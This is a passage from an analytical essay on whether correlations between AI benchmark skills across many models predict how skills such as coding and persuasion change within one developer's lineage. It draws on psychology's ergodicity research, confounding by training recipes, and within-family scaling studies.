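The conditions require more than individuals who all respond in the same way. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives the example of a researcher who asks several people to record their drinking and anxiety each evening. Everyone becomes less anxious by the same amount after a drink. The researcher then surveys a large sample on a single evening and finds that people who drank more are more anxious. The individuals all respond to alcohol in the same way, but differences in their long-run averages for drinking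 and anxiety are enough to reverse the correlation. Similarly, developers A, B and C all gain in coding and lose in persuasion at the same rate, and only their averages differ.

AI lineages almost by definition fail the stability condition, because their average scores rise as they become more capable. Studying gains instead of scores removes a steady upward trend, but the pattern of gains may also change when a developer adopts a new method, as some did with reasoning models. Hamaker and Schuurman note that a process can be roughly stable for a limited period even if it is not stable over a lifetime. A single stage of one training run might therefore come closer to meeting the condition than several years of releases.

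Lineages do not fully meet the other condition either. Some companies' models are better overall, and Epoch AI's "Claudiness" component is a sign that companies also have different strengths. This evidence is about levels of skill, so it only suggests that the developers' gains follow different patterns.

A defender of the inference could reply that lineages are more alike than people are. Nearly all developers use similar neural networks and begin by training them to predict text, while people differ in their genes, upbringing and schooling. The causes of differences between lineages also overlap more with the causes of change within one. Genes can explain differences between people but not changes within a person, as Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) observe in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. Computing power, by contrast,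 varies both between AI companies and between one company's successive models. And the two sets of correlations only need to be similar, not identical, for a table of many models to be a useful guide to one lineage.

This reply has some merit, because the two structures may still resemble each other when Molenaar's conditions fail, even though they are no longer guaranteed to match. Schmiedek and colleagues discuss a weaker condition, conditional ergodicity, in which the structures match once researchers have accounted for whatever affects only one of them. This condition may be easier to meet for AI models than for people.

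Even when lineages change in similar ways, a correlation across models can fail to hold within any of them. Developers A, B and C have identical patterns of change, yet the pooled correlation has the opposite sign from the correlation within each lineage. If lineages are alike, it is safer to generalize from one carefully measured lineage to the others than from a table of many models to a single lineage. The second inference also assumes that lineages differ from one another in the same way that each of them changes.

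### Level correlations and change correlations

Researchers calculate a level correlation from models' scores and a change correlation from the gains between successive models. To calculate the change correlation between coding and persuasion, they subtract each model's scores from its successor's and correlate the two sets of differences.

Any two quantities that grow steadily over time will have a strong level correlation. A child's height and vocabulary both increase every year, but growing taller does not improve vocabulary. The change correlation is a better test because it shows whether vocabulary grows unusually fast in the years when height does. Tucker-Drob, Brandmaier and Lindenberger (2019) give a similar warning about ageing in *Coupled Cognitive Changes in Adulthood*. If memory and reasoning both decline with age on average, they will look closely connected in scores from people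 of different ages, even if the people whose memory declines fastest are not the ones whose reasoning declines fastest.

However, a correlation between changes in skills does not show whether the skills go up or down. Here are three more invented lineages, each with three successive gains.

| Lineage | Coding gains | Persuasion gains | Change correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 5, 10, 15 | 2, 4, 6 | 1 |
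| E | 5, 10, 15 | 6, 4, 2 | −1 |
| F | 5, 10, 15 | −6, −4, −2 | 1 |

The descriptive reading of the lineage claim is true for D and E, where both skills rise with every release, and false for F, where persuasion always falls. But the change correlation is positive for D and F and negative for E. Developer E might have a fixed number of researchers and move some of them from persuasion to coding before each release. Developer F might be making general improvements that add 2, 4 and 6 points to persuasion, while its safety training removes 8 points each time.

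The average gain is therefore the right figure for the descriptive reading. The change correlation is only suggestive evidence for the causal reading, because a company that hires more people for every team at once would also produce a positive change correlation. For developers A, B and C, the change correlation is undefined because their coding gains are all the same size and a correlation requires variation.

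Human ageing also combines opposite average trends with a positive correlation between changes. Memory and reasoning tend to decline in later life, while knowledge can continue to grow. Yet people who lose less memory also gain more knowledge, according to the Max Planck Society's *People with less memory loss in old age gain more knowledge*, which reports on research by Tucker-Drob, Lindenberger and others. Someone who looked only at the averages would conclude that memory and knowledge change independently or even trade off.

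Level and change correlations are connected, because today's level is an earlier level plus all the changes since. As Tucker-Drob and colleagues explain, the covariance between two abilities at a later date has three sources:

- the covariance between the original levels;
- the covariance between the changes;
- any tendency for a high starting level in one ability to go with large changes in the other.

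Suppose coding and persuasion scores each start with a variance of 100 across lineages and correlate at 0.8, so their covariance is 80. Both scores then change, and the changes in each have a variance of 100 and are uncorrelated with the starting scores. If the changes in coding are uncorrelated with the changes in persuasion, the covariance stays at 80 while each variance doubles to 200, so the correlation falls to 0.4. If the changes correlate at 0.8, the correlation between the scores stays at 0.8.

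A correlation between skill levels can last long after its cause has gone. Tucker-Drob and colleagues suggest that adults' abilities might correlate partly because good schools improved several of them in childhood, even if nothing connects those abilities now. Similarly, companies that started with more money might have built first models that were better in every skill and kept some of that lead, even if their later gains in different skills were unrelated.

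This is unlikely to explain most of the correlation between standard benchmarks. Today's models are so far ahead of 2020's that their scores come mainly from gains made since then. But gains in different skills can correlate over many years without correlating from one release to the next. A developer could concentrate on coding for one model and conversation for the next, and end up ahead in both.

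### What studies of people found

Several studies have followed the same people over time, and they differ on how much the structure of differences between people reveals about change.

Schmiedek and colleagues collected the most detailed data on individuals. They paid 101 adults aged 20 to 31 to practise the same tasks on about 100 days over roughly six months. The analysis used nine tasks: three of perceptual speed, such as deciding whether two strings of digits match; three of memory for lists and positions; and three of working memory, in which people hold information in mind and update it. The researchers also tested everyone before and after the daily sessions to measure the usual correlations between people.

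In a study of 101 people, researchers found a much weaker general factor within individuals than between them. One measure was how evenly the nine tasks contribute to the largest component, with a maximum of 3 if all contribute equally. It was 2.93 between people and averaged 2.08 within people. After the researchers removed slow trends, such as improvement with practice, the within-person figure was 1.06. Individuals also differed considerably from one another, and every person's pattern differed from the between-person pattern by more than chance could explain.

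The researchers then removed the slow trends and used the correlations between people to predict how well each person would do on one task on a given day from their results on the other eight. For almost all tasks, the predictions were no better than assuming that the person would perform at their own average. People with good working memory usually have good memory for lists, but this correlation didn't help predict whether someone would remember a list unusually well on a day when their working memory was unusually good.

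A finished AI model does not have good and bad days as people do, so much of this daily variation has no counterpart in a lineage. Practice is more like training, because both produce lasting improvement. In the study, practice made the general factor within people look stronger. Anyone studying a lineage also has to choose whether to keep trends in the data or remove them. Keeping them shows whether skills rise together, while removing them shows whether unusually large gains in one skill accompany unusually large gains in another. Two studies that each report only one of these results may seem to contradict each other.

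Practice also changed what some of the tasks measured. The perceptual speed tasks correlated at 0.58 with the speed section of an established intelligence test before the daily sessions, but at only 0.28 afterwards. People had probably learned techniques that helped with these tasks but not with speed in general. AI developers can also raise scores in ways that are specific to a benchmark, so a study that uses the same benchmarks for every release may gradually stop measuring the skills it started with.

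Over longer periods, changes in people's abilities are much more closely connected. Tucker-Drob and colleagues combined 22 datasets that followed more than 30,000 adults and asked whether people who decline quickly in one ability also decline quickly in others. On average, 60% of the variation in how people changed was shared across abilities. This share rose from about 45% at age 35 to 70% at age 85. It was still at least 60% in studies that carefully controlled for dementia, so the result was not due to a small group of people with dementia declining in every ability at once.

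The correlations between people's cognitive abilities at one time only partly predicted how changes in those abilities correlated as people aged. Tests that were better indicators of general intelligence also tended to be better indicators of general decline, with a correlation of 0.49. In one sample, described in *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort*, a general factor accounted for 64% of the variation in levels of ability and 48% of the variation in changes. It accounted for 30% of the variation in changes in knowledge-based ability, compared with an average of 54% for memory, speed and visuospatial ability. Someone who knew only the levels would have correctly inferred that the changes had a general factor but overestimated its strength, especially for knowledge.

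For particular pairs of abilities, the correlation between levels can overstate or understate the correlation between changes. Tucker-Drob and colleagues cite studies in which cognitive ability and the senses were strongly related across people of different ages, but changes in the two were much more weakly related. Verbal knowledge and perceptual speed showed the opposite pattern, with different age trends but correlated changes. A comparison across AI models could therefore miss a real connection between coding and persuasion or suggest a false one.

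A strong general factor of change also does not imply a single cause. Tucker-Drob and colleagues allow that many separate biological processes could each affect several abilities. Schmiedek and colleagues mention that a general factor could also emerge because abilities help one another develop. Either mechanism would produce correlated changes in an AI lineage even if no single improvement raised every skill.

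We cannot distinguish these explanations by looking at correlated changes alone, so it helps to consider something known to raise test scores, such as schooling. When Norway increased compulsory education from seven years to nine, each extra year raised young men's IQ scores by an estimated 3.7 points. But an IQ score combines results from different tests, much as a capability index does for AI models, so it can rise because general ability has improved or because several specific skills have.

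Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with data on 1,091 Scots. Most had taken an intelligence test at age 11, in 1947, and all took ten different tests at about age 70. The ten scores all correlated positively, and parallel analysis indicated a single general factor. The researchers then compared three models, all accounting for the score at age 11. In the first, schooling affected the later scores only by raising the general factor. In the second, it also affected particular tests directly. In the third, it had only direct effects on particular tests.

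The model with only direct effects fitted best. It linked schooling to seven of the ten tests, most strongly to remembering a story. More schooling therefore went with better scores on most tests, even though the model included no increase in general ability. The other three tests all involved holding information briefly in mind. They matter most for the question about AI, because they correlated with all the other tests across people but had no link to schooling in the model.

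The evidence against an effect on general ability is suggestive but not decisive. All three models fitted the data well, and the best fitted only modestly better than the others. Schooling was not randomly assigned, so other differences between people who left school early and late could have affected the results. With a single test at age 11, the researchers could not measure how each skill had changed. Nearly 60 years had also passed, and an early improvement in general ability might have faded. Giving the full set of tests before and soon after the schooling would have answered some of these objections.

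Ageing affects many abilities together, while schooling teaches some skills and not others, so it is not surprising that studies of ageing, practice and schooling reach different answers. In all of this research, people who did well on one test tended to do well on others, so no one could have used that correlation to predict which result each study would find. A new AI model may combine a general improvement, which could resemble ageing in its breadth, with training on chosen tasks, which is more like schooling. Whether it gets better at persuasion as it gets better at coding depends on that combination, and the only way to find out is to test both skills in the old model and the new one.

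## Shared training recipes as an explanation of the correlation

Two skills can correlate across AI models even if neither helps the other, because anything that improves both will produce a correlation. In a causal diagram, an arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. If learning to code made a model more persuasive, the diagram would have an arrow from coding to persuasion. This is called transfer. A common cause has arrows to both coding and persuasion, and the diagram doesn't need an arrow between the two skills. At least five common causes are plausible for AI models.

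| Common cause | Path to the two skills | Effect on persuasion if nobody works on it |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Later date → newer methods, better data and larger budgets → both skills | Depends on which of these changed |
| Model size and computing power | Larger training run → better prediction of all kinds of text → both skills | It rises |
| Overlapping training text | More learned from the same web text → both skills | It rises if the text contains enough persuasion |
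| A shared list of benchmarks | Larger budget → separate work on each listed skill → both skills | It stays where it was |
| Descent | One strong model → many altered copies that are strong at both skills | The copies stay near the original's level |

Statisticians call such an outside cause a confounder, because people can mistake its effects for an effect of one skill on the other. A confounder undermines an argument for transfer, but not always the lineage claim. For example, a larger training run that improved both coding and persuasion would support even the causal reading of that claim. But if developers work separately on each skill on a shared list, the correlation is no reason to expect gains in a skill that isn't on the list.

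### The same scores in two worlds

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI describes a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability drives every score, and a "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each skill separately but work on all of them. These correspond roughly to the second and fourth rows of the table. A hypothetical example with two companies, G and H, shows why we cannot use scores to tell these worlds apart.

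| Model | Deep world: general ability. Contingent world: millions of dollars spent on each skill so far | Coding | Maths | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 1 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| G2 | 2 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| G3 | 4 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| H1 | 3 | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| H2 | 6 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| H3 | 7 | 70 | 55 | 45 |

In the deep world, each unit of general ability adds 10 points to coding and 5 points each to maths and persuasion. In the contingent world, there is no general ability, and spending on a skill raises only that skill. A million dollars raises coding by 10 points, or either maths or persuasion by 5. Both companies spend equally on all three skills because their customers want all three.

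The scores are the same in both worlds, so the correlation matrices are too. Every pair of skills has a correlation of 1, both across the six models and within each company's lineage, and the gains from one release to the next also correlate perfectly. Real scores are noisier, but the same noise would lower the correlations equally in both worlds. Skills can therefore correlate perfectly within a lineage even if they have nothing to do with one another.

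The two worlds produce different scores when a company stops working on one of the skills. Suppose company G's next model, G4, scores 60 at coding and 50 at maths, and nobody at G has worked on persuasion since G3. In the deep world, G4's general ability has risen to 6, so its persuasion score is 40. In the contingent world, its persuasion score is still 30.

Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world because Claude models have a distinctive profile (the "Claudiness" component), but he considers this weak evidence and is sure that some skill carries over between tasks. He thinks developers' heavy spending on specialised data, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries, might be stronger evidence. But developers might buy that data even if training on it improves many other skills.

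Burnham also proposes testing whether scores follow general capability on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on. But outsiders don't know what developers trained on, so they can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark. Haznitrama and colleagues come close to this test with their picture puzzles. Their result fits the contingent world, but it rests on only ten models.

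### Release date and model size

Release date inflates the correlations between benchmarks whose results span many years. According to Epoch AI, this helps explain why correlations are high even for tests such as FrontierMath, on which current models differ.

If two benchmarks each correlate with release date at 0.7, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at about 0.5 (0.7 × 0.7). In Zhu's sample from July 2026, the general factor correlated with release date at about 0.7, and the benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.79 on average. Release date therefore probably accounts for a large part of the correlation between benchmarks, but not all of it.

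Zhu tested this by removing the part of each benchmark's scores that release date predicted, then repeating the factor analysis. With three factors, the first factor's share of the variance the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Computing power explained little more once release date was accounted for, although figures for it exist for only some of the models.

A model's date stands for the newer data, algorithms and post-training methods that developers had by then, and Zhu stresses that the part of the scores that changes with date includes real progress. Removing that part shows how much models of the same age still have in common, but not whether the progress came from one general improvement or from many separate ones.

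The most detailed evidence on model size comes from an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Kearns analysed 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks, which ranged from evaluating logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. An ordinary factor analysis gave one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the common variance. A model's parameter count predicted 47% of the variation in that factor. Kearns concludes that the factor is mostly a stand-in for size, which is a design choice, and that researchers are wrong to treat it as a general ability.

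The thesis supports a weaker conclusion, that model size alone does not account for the correlation between tasks. After Kearns removed the effect of size from every task, the average correlation fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. Parameter count is a crude measure of scale because it leaves out how much text a model trained on, so computing power might account for some of the remaining correlation.

Kearns also reports that the dominant factor disappears in a better statistical model, which splits it into three factors with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. That model includes size and allows scores to follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. A version with only the S-shaped curve gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, not size, seems to have removed the dominant factor. Kearns acknowledges that the analysis is purely observational and cannot establish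 causation.

If Kearns is right about size anyway, the general factor would poorly describe what a model can do. But the claim that skills rise together within a lineage would be more plausible, since developers could raise many skills at once by building a larger model.

### Shared text and shared targets

Developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer notes that this could make scores correlate even if the models have no general mechanism in common. Some models learn much more of this text than others, and because it covers programming, history and political argument together, those models will tend to know more about each. Text that every model had learned equally well would not have this effect, because a correlation requires differences between models.

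Shared wrong answers are better evidence of a common source than shared right ones, since two good models will agree on the right answers even if they have no source in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often than others. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

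Shared training text would explain these results, but so would questions with one especially tempting wrong answer. Benchmark answer keys also contain mistakes, and strong models would agree on those questions because they all gave the correct answer. Kim and colleagues did not examine whether skills correlate, so their results are only indirect evidence about the general factor. The results do make it hard to treat models from different companies as unconnected.

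Developers also try to raise their models' scores on the same tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much this had affected scores by 2024. Some developers had added material that resembled the tests, such as question-and-answer exercises, to their pretraining text. Others had tried different mixtures of text and kept the ones that gave the best benchmark scores. Neither practice requires training on the test questions themselves.

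Among the 56 models in the study, those trained after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU's exam questions and 19 points higher on GSM8K's school maths problems than earlier models trained with the same computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and both leads shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. They also gave the extra training to copies of the older models. These copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads.

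Newer models were therefore better at both exam knowledge and maths largely because developers had prepared them for both tests. This is how scores would rise together in the contingent world. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate version of this preparation. Choosing pretraining text to match a single benchmark raised the score on that benchmark but often lowered others. Choosing text to match ten benchmarks at once gave better results on nine of them than the standard ways of selecting text. A developer who targets several skills at once can thus make them rise together, even when targeting one alone would have weakened others.

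In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that giving every model the same preparation strengthened the correlation. It should have weakened the correlation if this kind of preparation were the main source. They took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and trained each one separately for each of 24 benchmarks before testing it. Average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means an identical order, and the first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Uneven preparation had therefore made the general factor look weaker than it was.

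The extra training does not seem to have created this agreement. Among models that had only been pretrained, those that were better at predicting new text before the extra training also did better on the benchmarks after it. The first component also rose with the computing power used in pretraining. This points to something like the deep world, though it shows a general capacity to learn tasks, because every model was trained on every task before the test.

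Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found a similar gap between potential and performance in maths. Versions of one maths model with further training in reasoning beat the original by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then trained all of them on the test questions, with the correct answer to only one example, and the lead almost vanished. A version trained on answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage, so familiarity with the task did not always fully explain the better scores.

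Each world may therefore describe part of what happens. More computing power seems to raise a model's potential in many skills at once, but its score on a particular test also depends on whether anyone has prepared it for that kind of task. A company that never works on persuasion might release a larger model that is barely more persuasive than the last one but could become much more persuasive with a little training. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies tested persuasion. If it is right, a low score is weak reassurance when other people can train the model further.

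### Models as relatives

Many models in a large table are altered copies of other models in it. Developers fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of data. They merge models by combining their parameters, and they distil a model by training another to imitate its answers. Each result appears on a leaderboard as a new model, although it may have inherited most of its skills from earlier models.

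Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. Suppose someone records the size and habitat of 20 species of whale and 20 species of bat. Living in water would correlate almost perfectly with being large. But the whales all live in water because their common ancestor did, so they don't provide 20 separate pieces of evidence that water makes animals large. Most of the correlation comes from a single difference between two ancient groups. Similarly, 20 fine-tunes of a model that is good at coding and maths and 20 fine-tunes of a model that is bad at both would show a very high correlation between the two skills, but that correlation would depend on only two original models.

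A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much information such a table holds. If n models come in families of m members each, and the scores of two members of the same family correlate at r, the average score is about as reliable as one from

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

unrelated models. For 400 models in families of 40, with a correlation of 0.9 inside each family, the answer is about 11. Calculations that treat all 400 as independent will make the result look far more certain than it is. The problem can affect even the largest samples. The leaderboard that Kearns used had 4,576 models but only 64 distinct architectures.

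Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, compared language models much as geneticists compare variants of a gene in two populations. They cut off passages of maths and computer code partway through, asked 156 models to continue them, and measured how often two models produced the same next few characters. From these similarities, they drew family trees that largely matched what was publicly known about how the models were related. They also used the similarities to predict benchmark scores. Because scores are so alike within a family, they tested the predictions for each family with a method fitted only to the other families.

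The comparison with species is imperfect because a merged or distilled model can have several parents. Outsiders also may not know which models are related. In the HELM data, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public information that connected the two.

Ilić and Gignac still found a strong general factor after removing near-copies, and Zhu's much smaller sample of leading models also has one, so the correlation between skills is not false just because some models descend from others. But counting models can greatly exaggerate how much evidence there is, and close copies reveal little about what happens when a model becomes more capable.

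### When a confounded correlation still predicts

Someone could accept all of this and still argue that correlations across models can predict skill changes within a lineage. A falling barometer is a good reason to expect rain because air pressure affects both, even though pushing the needle down would not make it rain. Similarly, if larger training runs and broader data have improved coding and persuasion together, and every developer keeps using them, models that are better at coding will probably continue to be better at persuasion. Someone who only wants to forecast the next model's skills does not need to know whether one skill helps the other.

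This reply holds even in the contingent world. Burnham argues that developers trying to improve everything at once have the money and technology to continue, as long as they can get suitable training data and enough computing power. He doubts there is any limit in principle, although progress would still depend on continued investment.

The forecast depends on the recipe staying the same in a particular sense. In an invented lineage, for example, two causes contribute to each release.

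| Source of the gain | Coding, past releases | Persuasion, past releases | Coding, next release | Persuasion, next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training run | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Coding exercises | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

In the past, each 10-point gain in coding came with a 3-point gain in persuasion. The next model also gains 10 points in coding, so a forecaster would expect it to gain another 3 in persuasion, but it gains only 1. The larger training run still improves persuasion by half as much as coding, but the developer now gets most of its coding gains from exercises that do nothing for persuasion.

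The forecast is guaranteed to hold, apart from noise, if two conditions are met:

- **The same mixture.** The causes contribute to the coding gain in the same proportions as before.
- **The same effects.** Each cause still improves persuasion by as much, relative to coding, as it did before.

If either condition fails, the forecast will be wrong unless the errors cancel. The first condition fails in the table. The second would fail if the developer removed persuasive writing from the training text, because a larger training run would then improve persuasion less than it used to. It would also fail if the model had already learned most of what web text can teach about persuasion but still had much to learn about code. However, if a general shortage of money or data slowed every cause by the same proportion, both skills would improve more slowly but the ratio between them would stay the same.

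Developers change their training recipes. Krakauer attributes the apparent weakening of the general factor to the arrival of reasoning models, and a change of that kind would make forecasts based on earlier releases less reliable.

A forecast about a skill that nobody has measured is riskier still, because there is no past ratio to use. The forecaster has to assume that the skill will behave like those in the table. That assumption is more reasonable if computing power produced most of the correlation, because an unmeasured skill such as persuasion may well have risen too. But if the correlation came from developers working through the same list of benchmarks, it gives no reason to think persuasion has risen, because persuasion is seldom on the list.

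## Statistical models that compare models within families

Comparing models from the same family removes many of the differences in data, budget and method that inflate correlations across the market. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 were trained by the same developer in a similar way, so most of the difference between their scores should come from their size. However, a typical family has only three to five models, too few to show a reliable trend. Researchers therefore analyse many families together, letting some features vary between families and assuming that others are the same, which means they cannot test those assumptions.

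### Each family with its own rate of improvement

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data or computing power. Developers usually fit one by training a series of ever larger models, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used scores for 77 existing models from 21 families. They had finished pretraining but had no instruction tuning. The method depends on two equations:

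capabilities = θ × log(computing power) + ν

benchmark score = γ × capabilities

The logarithm means that, within a family, every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to a given capability. A model has several capabilities, so θ, ν and γ each contain one number per capability. Each family has its own θ, the rate at which it turns computing power into each capability, and its own ν, its starting level in each. Each benchmark has its own loadings, γ, which are the same for all families.

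Ruan and colleagues identified the capabilities by applying principal component analysis to benchmarks in knowledge, common sense, maths, programming and other subjects. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family trained by a consistent recipe, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computing power. The linear fit explained more than 90% of the variation, even in specialised families such as StarCoder, whose models were trained mainly on code.

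This is better evidence for the lineage claim than a correlation across the market, because it compares models only within each family. But the 90% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a straight line closely fits almost any three rising points. If three evenly spaced models scored 0, 1 and 3, the second gain would be twice the first, yet a line would still account for 96% of the variation.

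The first component can also rise while a particular skill falls. Suppose a family gains 3 units of general capability and loses 1 unit of a second capability with each tenfold increase in computing power. A benchmark with loadings of 0.3 and 0.2 on these two capabilities would rise by 0.7, but one with loadings of 0.2 and 0.8 would fall by 0.2. A rising average therefore doesn't show that every skill is rising.

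Ruan and colleagues also predicted the performance of stronger models, including some that developers had not yet released. They used data from models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's computing power, so they predicted its agent score from its scores on other benchmarks. The accurate prediction supports the population claim, but it didn't use the family trends.

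### Each family with its own starting level

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, objected that most families have too few models to estimate a separate rate for each one. An earlier approach by Owen avoided this problem by ignoring families altogether, which made predictions less accurate. Sloth is a compromise in which families have different starting levels but share the same rates:

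skill = α + β₁ log(size) + β₂ log(text) + β₃ log(size) log(text)

Here α is the family's starting level in that skill, size is the number of parameters, and text is the amount of training text. The last term allows extra text to help large models more or less than small ones. An S-shaped curve then turns a weighted sum of the skills into a benchmark score, and the weights are the same for all families.

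To test the formula, the researchers hid all but the smallest model in a family and predicted the larger models' scores. Across 12 benchmarks and a dataset of 30 families, Sloth often predicted these scores better than the alternatives. This suggests that shared rates are a reasonable approximation, at least for forecasting, but it doesn't show that every family follows them. Because the formula gives every family the same rates, Sloth cannot detect a family whose skills diverge as its models grow.

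Sloth found three skills, which the researchers called reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mostly on model size, while knowledge depended on both size and training text. Instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following in every family they plotted, and it affected that skill much more than size or training text did. Its effects on reasoning and knowledge were mixed. The names are subjective. When the researchers used two skills instead of three, instruction following blended into the others.

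Maia Polo and colleagues also predicted how well Llama 3 70B Instruct would do on a test of emotional intelligence, using mostly reasoning and knowledge, and came reasonably close. Of the skills predicted in this line of research, emotional intelligence is the closest to persuasion. But the prediction covers only one model and one test, and persuading someone takes more than recognising their feelings.

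### Separating family differences from the effects of scale

Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, used nearly the same equation for a larger group of 285 models:

skill = family term + slope × model features

The features are again model size, amount of training text and their product. The main change is that the family terms come from a bell-shaped distribution, and a family's terms for different skills can correlate. These correlations show whether a family that is good at one skill for its size and training text is also good at another. The slopes separately show how each skill changes as models get larger or train on more text.

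Some family correlations were substantial. Logical and linguistic reasoning, for instance, correlated at more than 0.5 with both maths and common sense. The slopes were all clearly positive but differed between skills.

| Skill | Slope on model size | Slope on training text |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Instruction following | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logical and linguistic reasoning | 0.66 | 0.45 |

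A developer that increases both size and training text should therefore expect all four skills to rise, as the lineage claim predicts. But a developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose how to divide it between size and text. With about 1.6 × 10²² calculations, the best model for maths would have 0.18 billion parameters and train on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), while the best model for common sense would have 17.8 billion parameters and train on only 0.15 trillion tokens. Both designs lie at the edge of the range the researchers allowed, so they are not practical recipes. They do show that the effect of more computing power depends on how it is used. Moving the same computing power from size to text would improve maths but weaken common sense.

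Cai and colleagues treat a fine-tuned version as a separate family, because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. The base and chat versions of Yi-1.5 therefore have different family terms. The chat version was clearly better at following instructions, but the two differed little in the other skills.

This choice leaves few models in each family. With 285 models in 170 families, at least 55 families contain only one model, and a single model provides no information about changes within a family. Such models can still influence the slopes, because the framework assumes that a family's quality is unrelated to the size of its models. If companies with better data also build larger models, the framework's estimated effect of size will include some of the benefit of the data. Sloth is less prone to this error because it estimates each family's starting level freely, so its slopes come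 from differences within families. Cai and colleagues leave the possibility that families have different slopes to future work.

### Size and post-training in 4,000 models

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,281 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hugging Face ran for openly available models. Many entries were altered copies of a few originals. Counting these copies as independent evidence, which is called pseudo-replication, exaggerates how much evidence there is and gives the most popular families too much influence.

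The leaderboard has six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows exact instructions, such as using a keyword a set number of times. MATH Level 5 has hard maths problems, MMLU-Pro tests knowledge of many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. BBH has various difficult reasoning tasks, and MuSR requires several steps of reasoning about a story.

The researchers first estimated how much of the variation in scores was associated with features of the models and benchmarks. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%. The contributor, roughly whoever submitted the model, accounted for 8.6%, compared with 4.2% for architecture and 1.9% for the type of post-training. Contributors use different data and training methods, but the category also reflects how well they document their models, so the 8.6% does not measure contributors' skill.

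The interactions with benchmarks are more useful for the lineage claim. Contributors differ mainly in how good their models are overall, while types of post-training differ mainly in which benchmarks their models do relatively well on. Only 3.7% of the variation came from contributors being unusually good or bad at particular benchmarks, less than half of their overall effect. Post-training accounted for 1.9% of the variation through its effect on overall scores and 4.9% through its effect on relative performance across benchmarks.

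Hardy and colleagues then used a bifactor model, which splits performance into one general factor and a separate factor for each benchmark:

chance of a correct answer = σ(a × general factor + c × benchmark factor − difficulty)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve, and a and c are the question's loadings on the two factors. The factors are uncorrelated by design, so the IFEval factor, for example, contains only the part of instruction following that general ability does not predict. Of the six structures the researchers tried, this one best balanced accuracy and simplicity. But bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor in human data, and nobody knows whether they do the same for AI.

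A second equation relates each factor to the features of a model:

factor = β × log₁₀(parameters) + post-training effects + contributor effect + remainder

The table gives β, the effect of having ten times as many parameters, and the effect of one post-training category. This category is instruction-tuned models that use a chat template, a fixed format for conversations. Reliability is close to 1 when an estimate changes little from one sample of test questions to another, and close to 0 when it changes a lot.

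| Factor | Effect of ten times the parameters | Reliability | Effect of chat template | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| MATH Level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 | 0.44 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 | 0.47 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 1.82 | 0.99 |

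Larger models do better on all six benchmarks, including IFEval, even though the effect of size on the IFEval factor is −0.08. This is because a larger model also has more of the general factor, which helps on every benchmark. For a question that depends equally on the general factor and the benchmark's own factor, with loadings of 1, the total effect of size would be 1.05 − 0.08 = 0.97 on IFEval and 1.57 on MMLU-Pro. The benchmark factors only show where larger models improve by more or less than expected.

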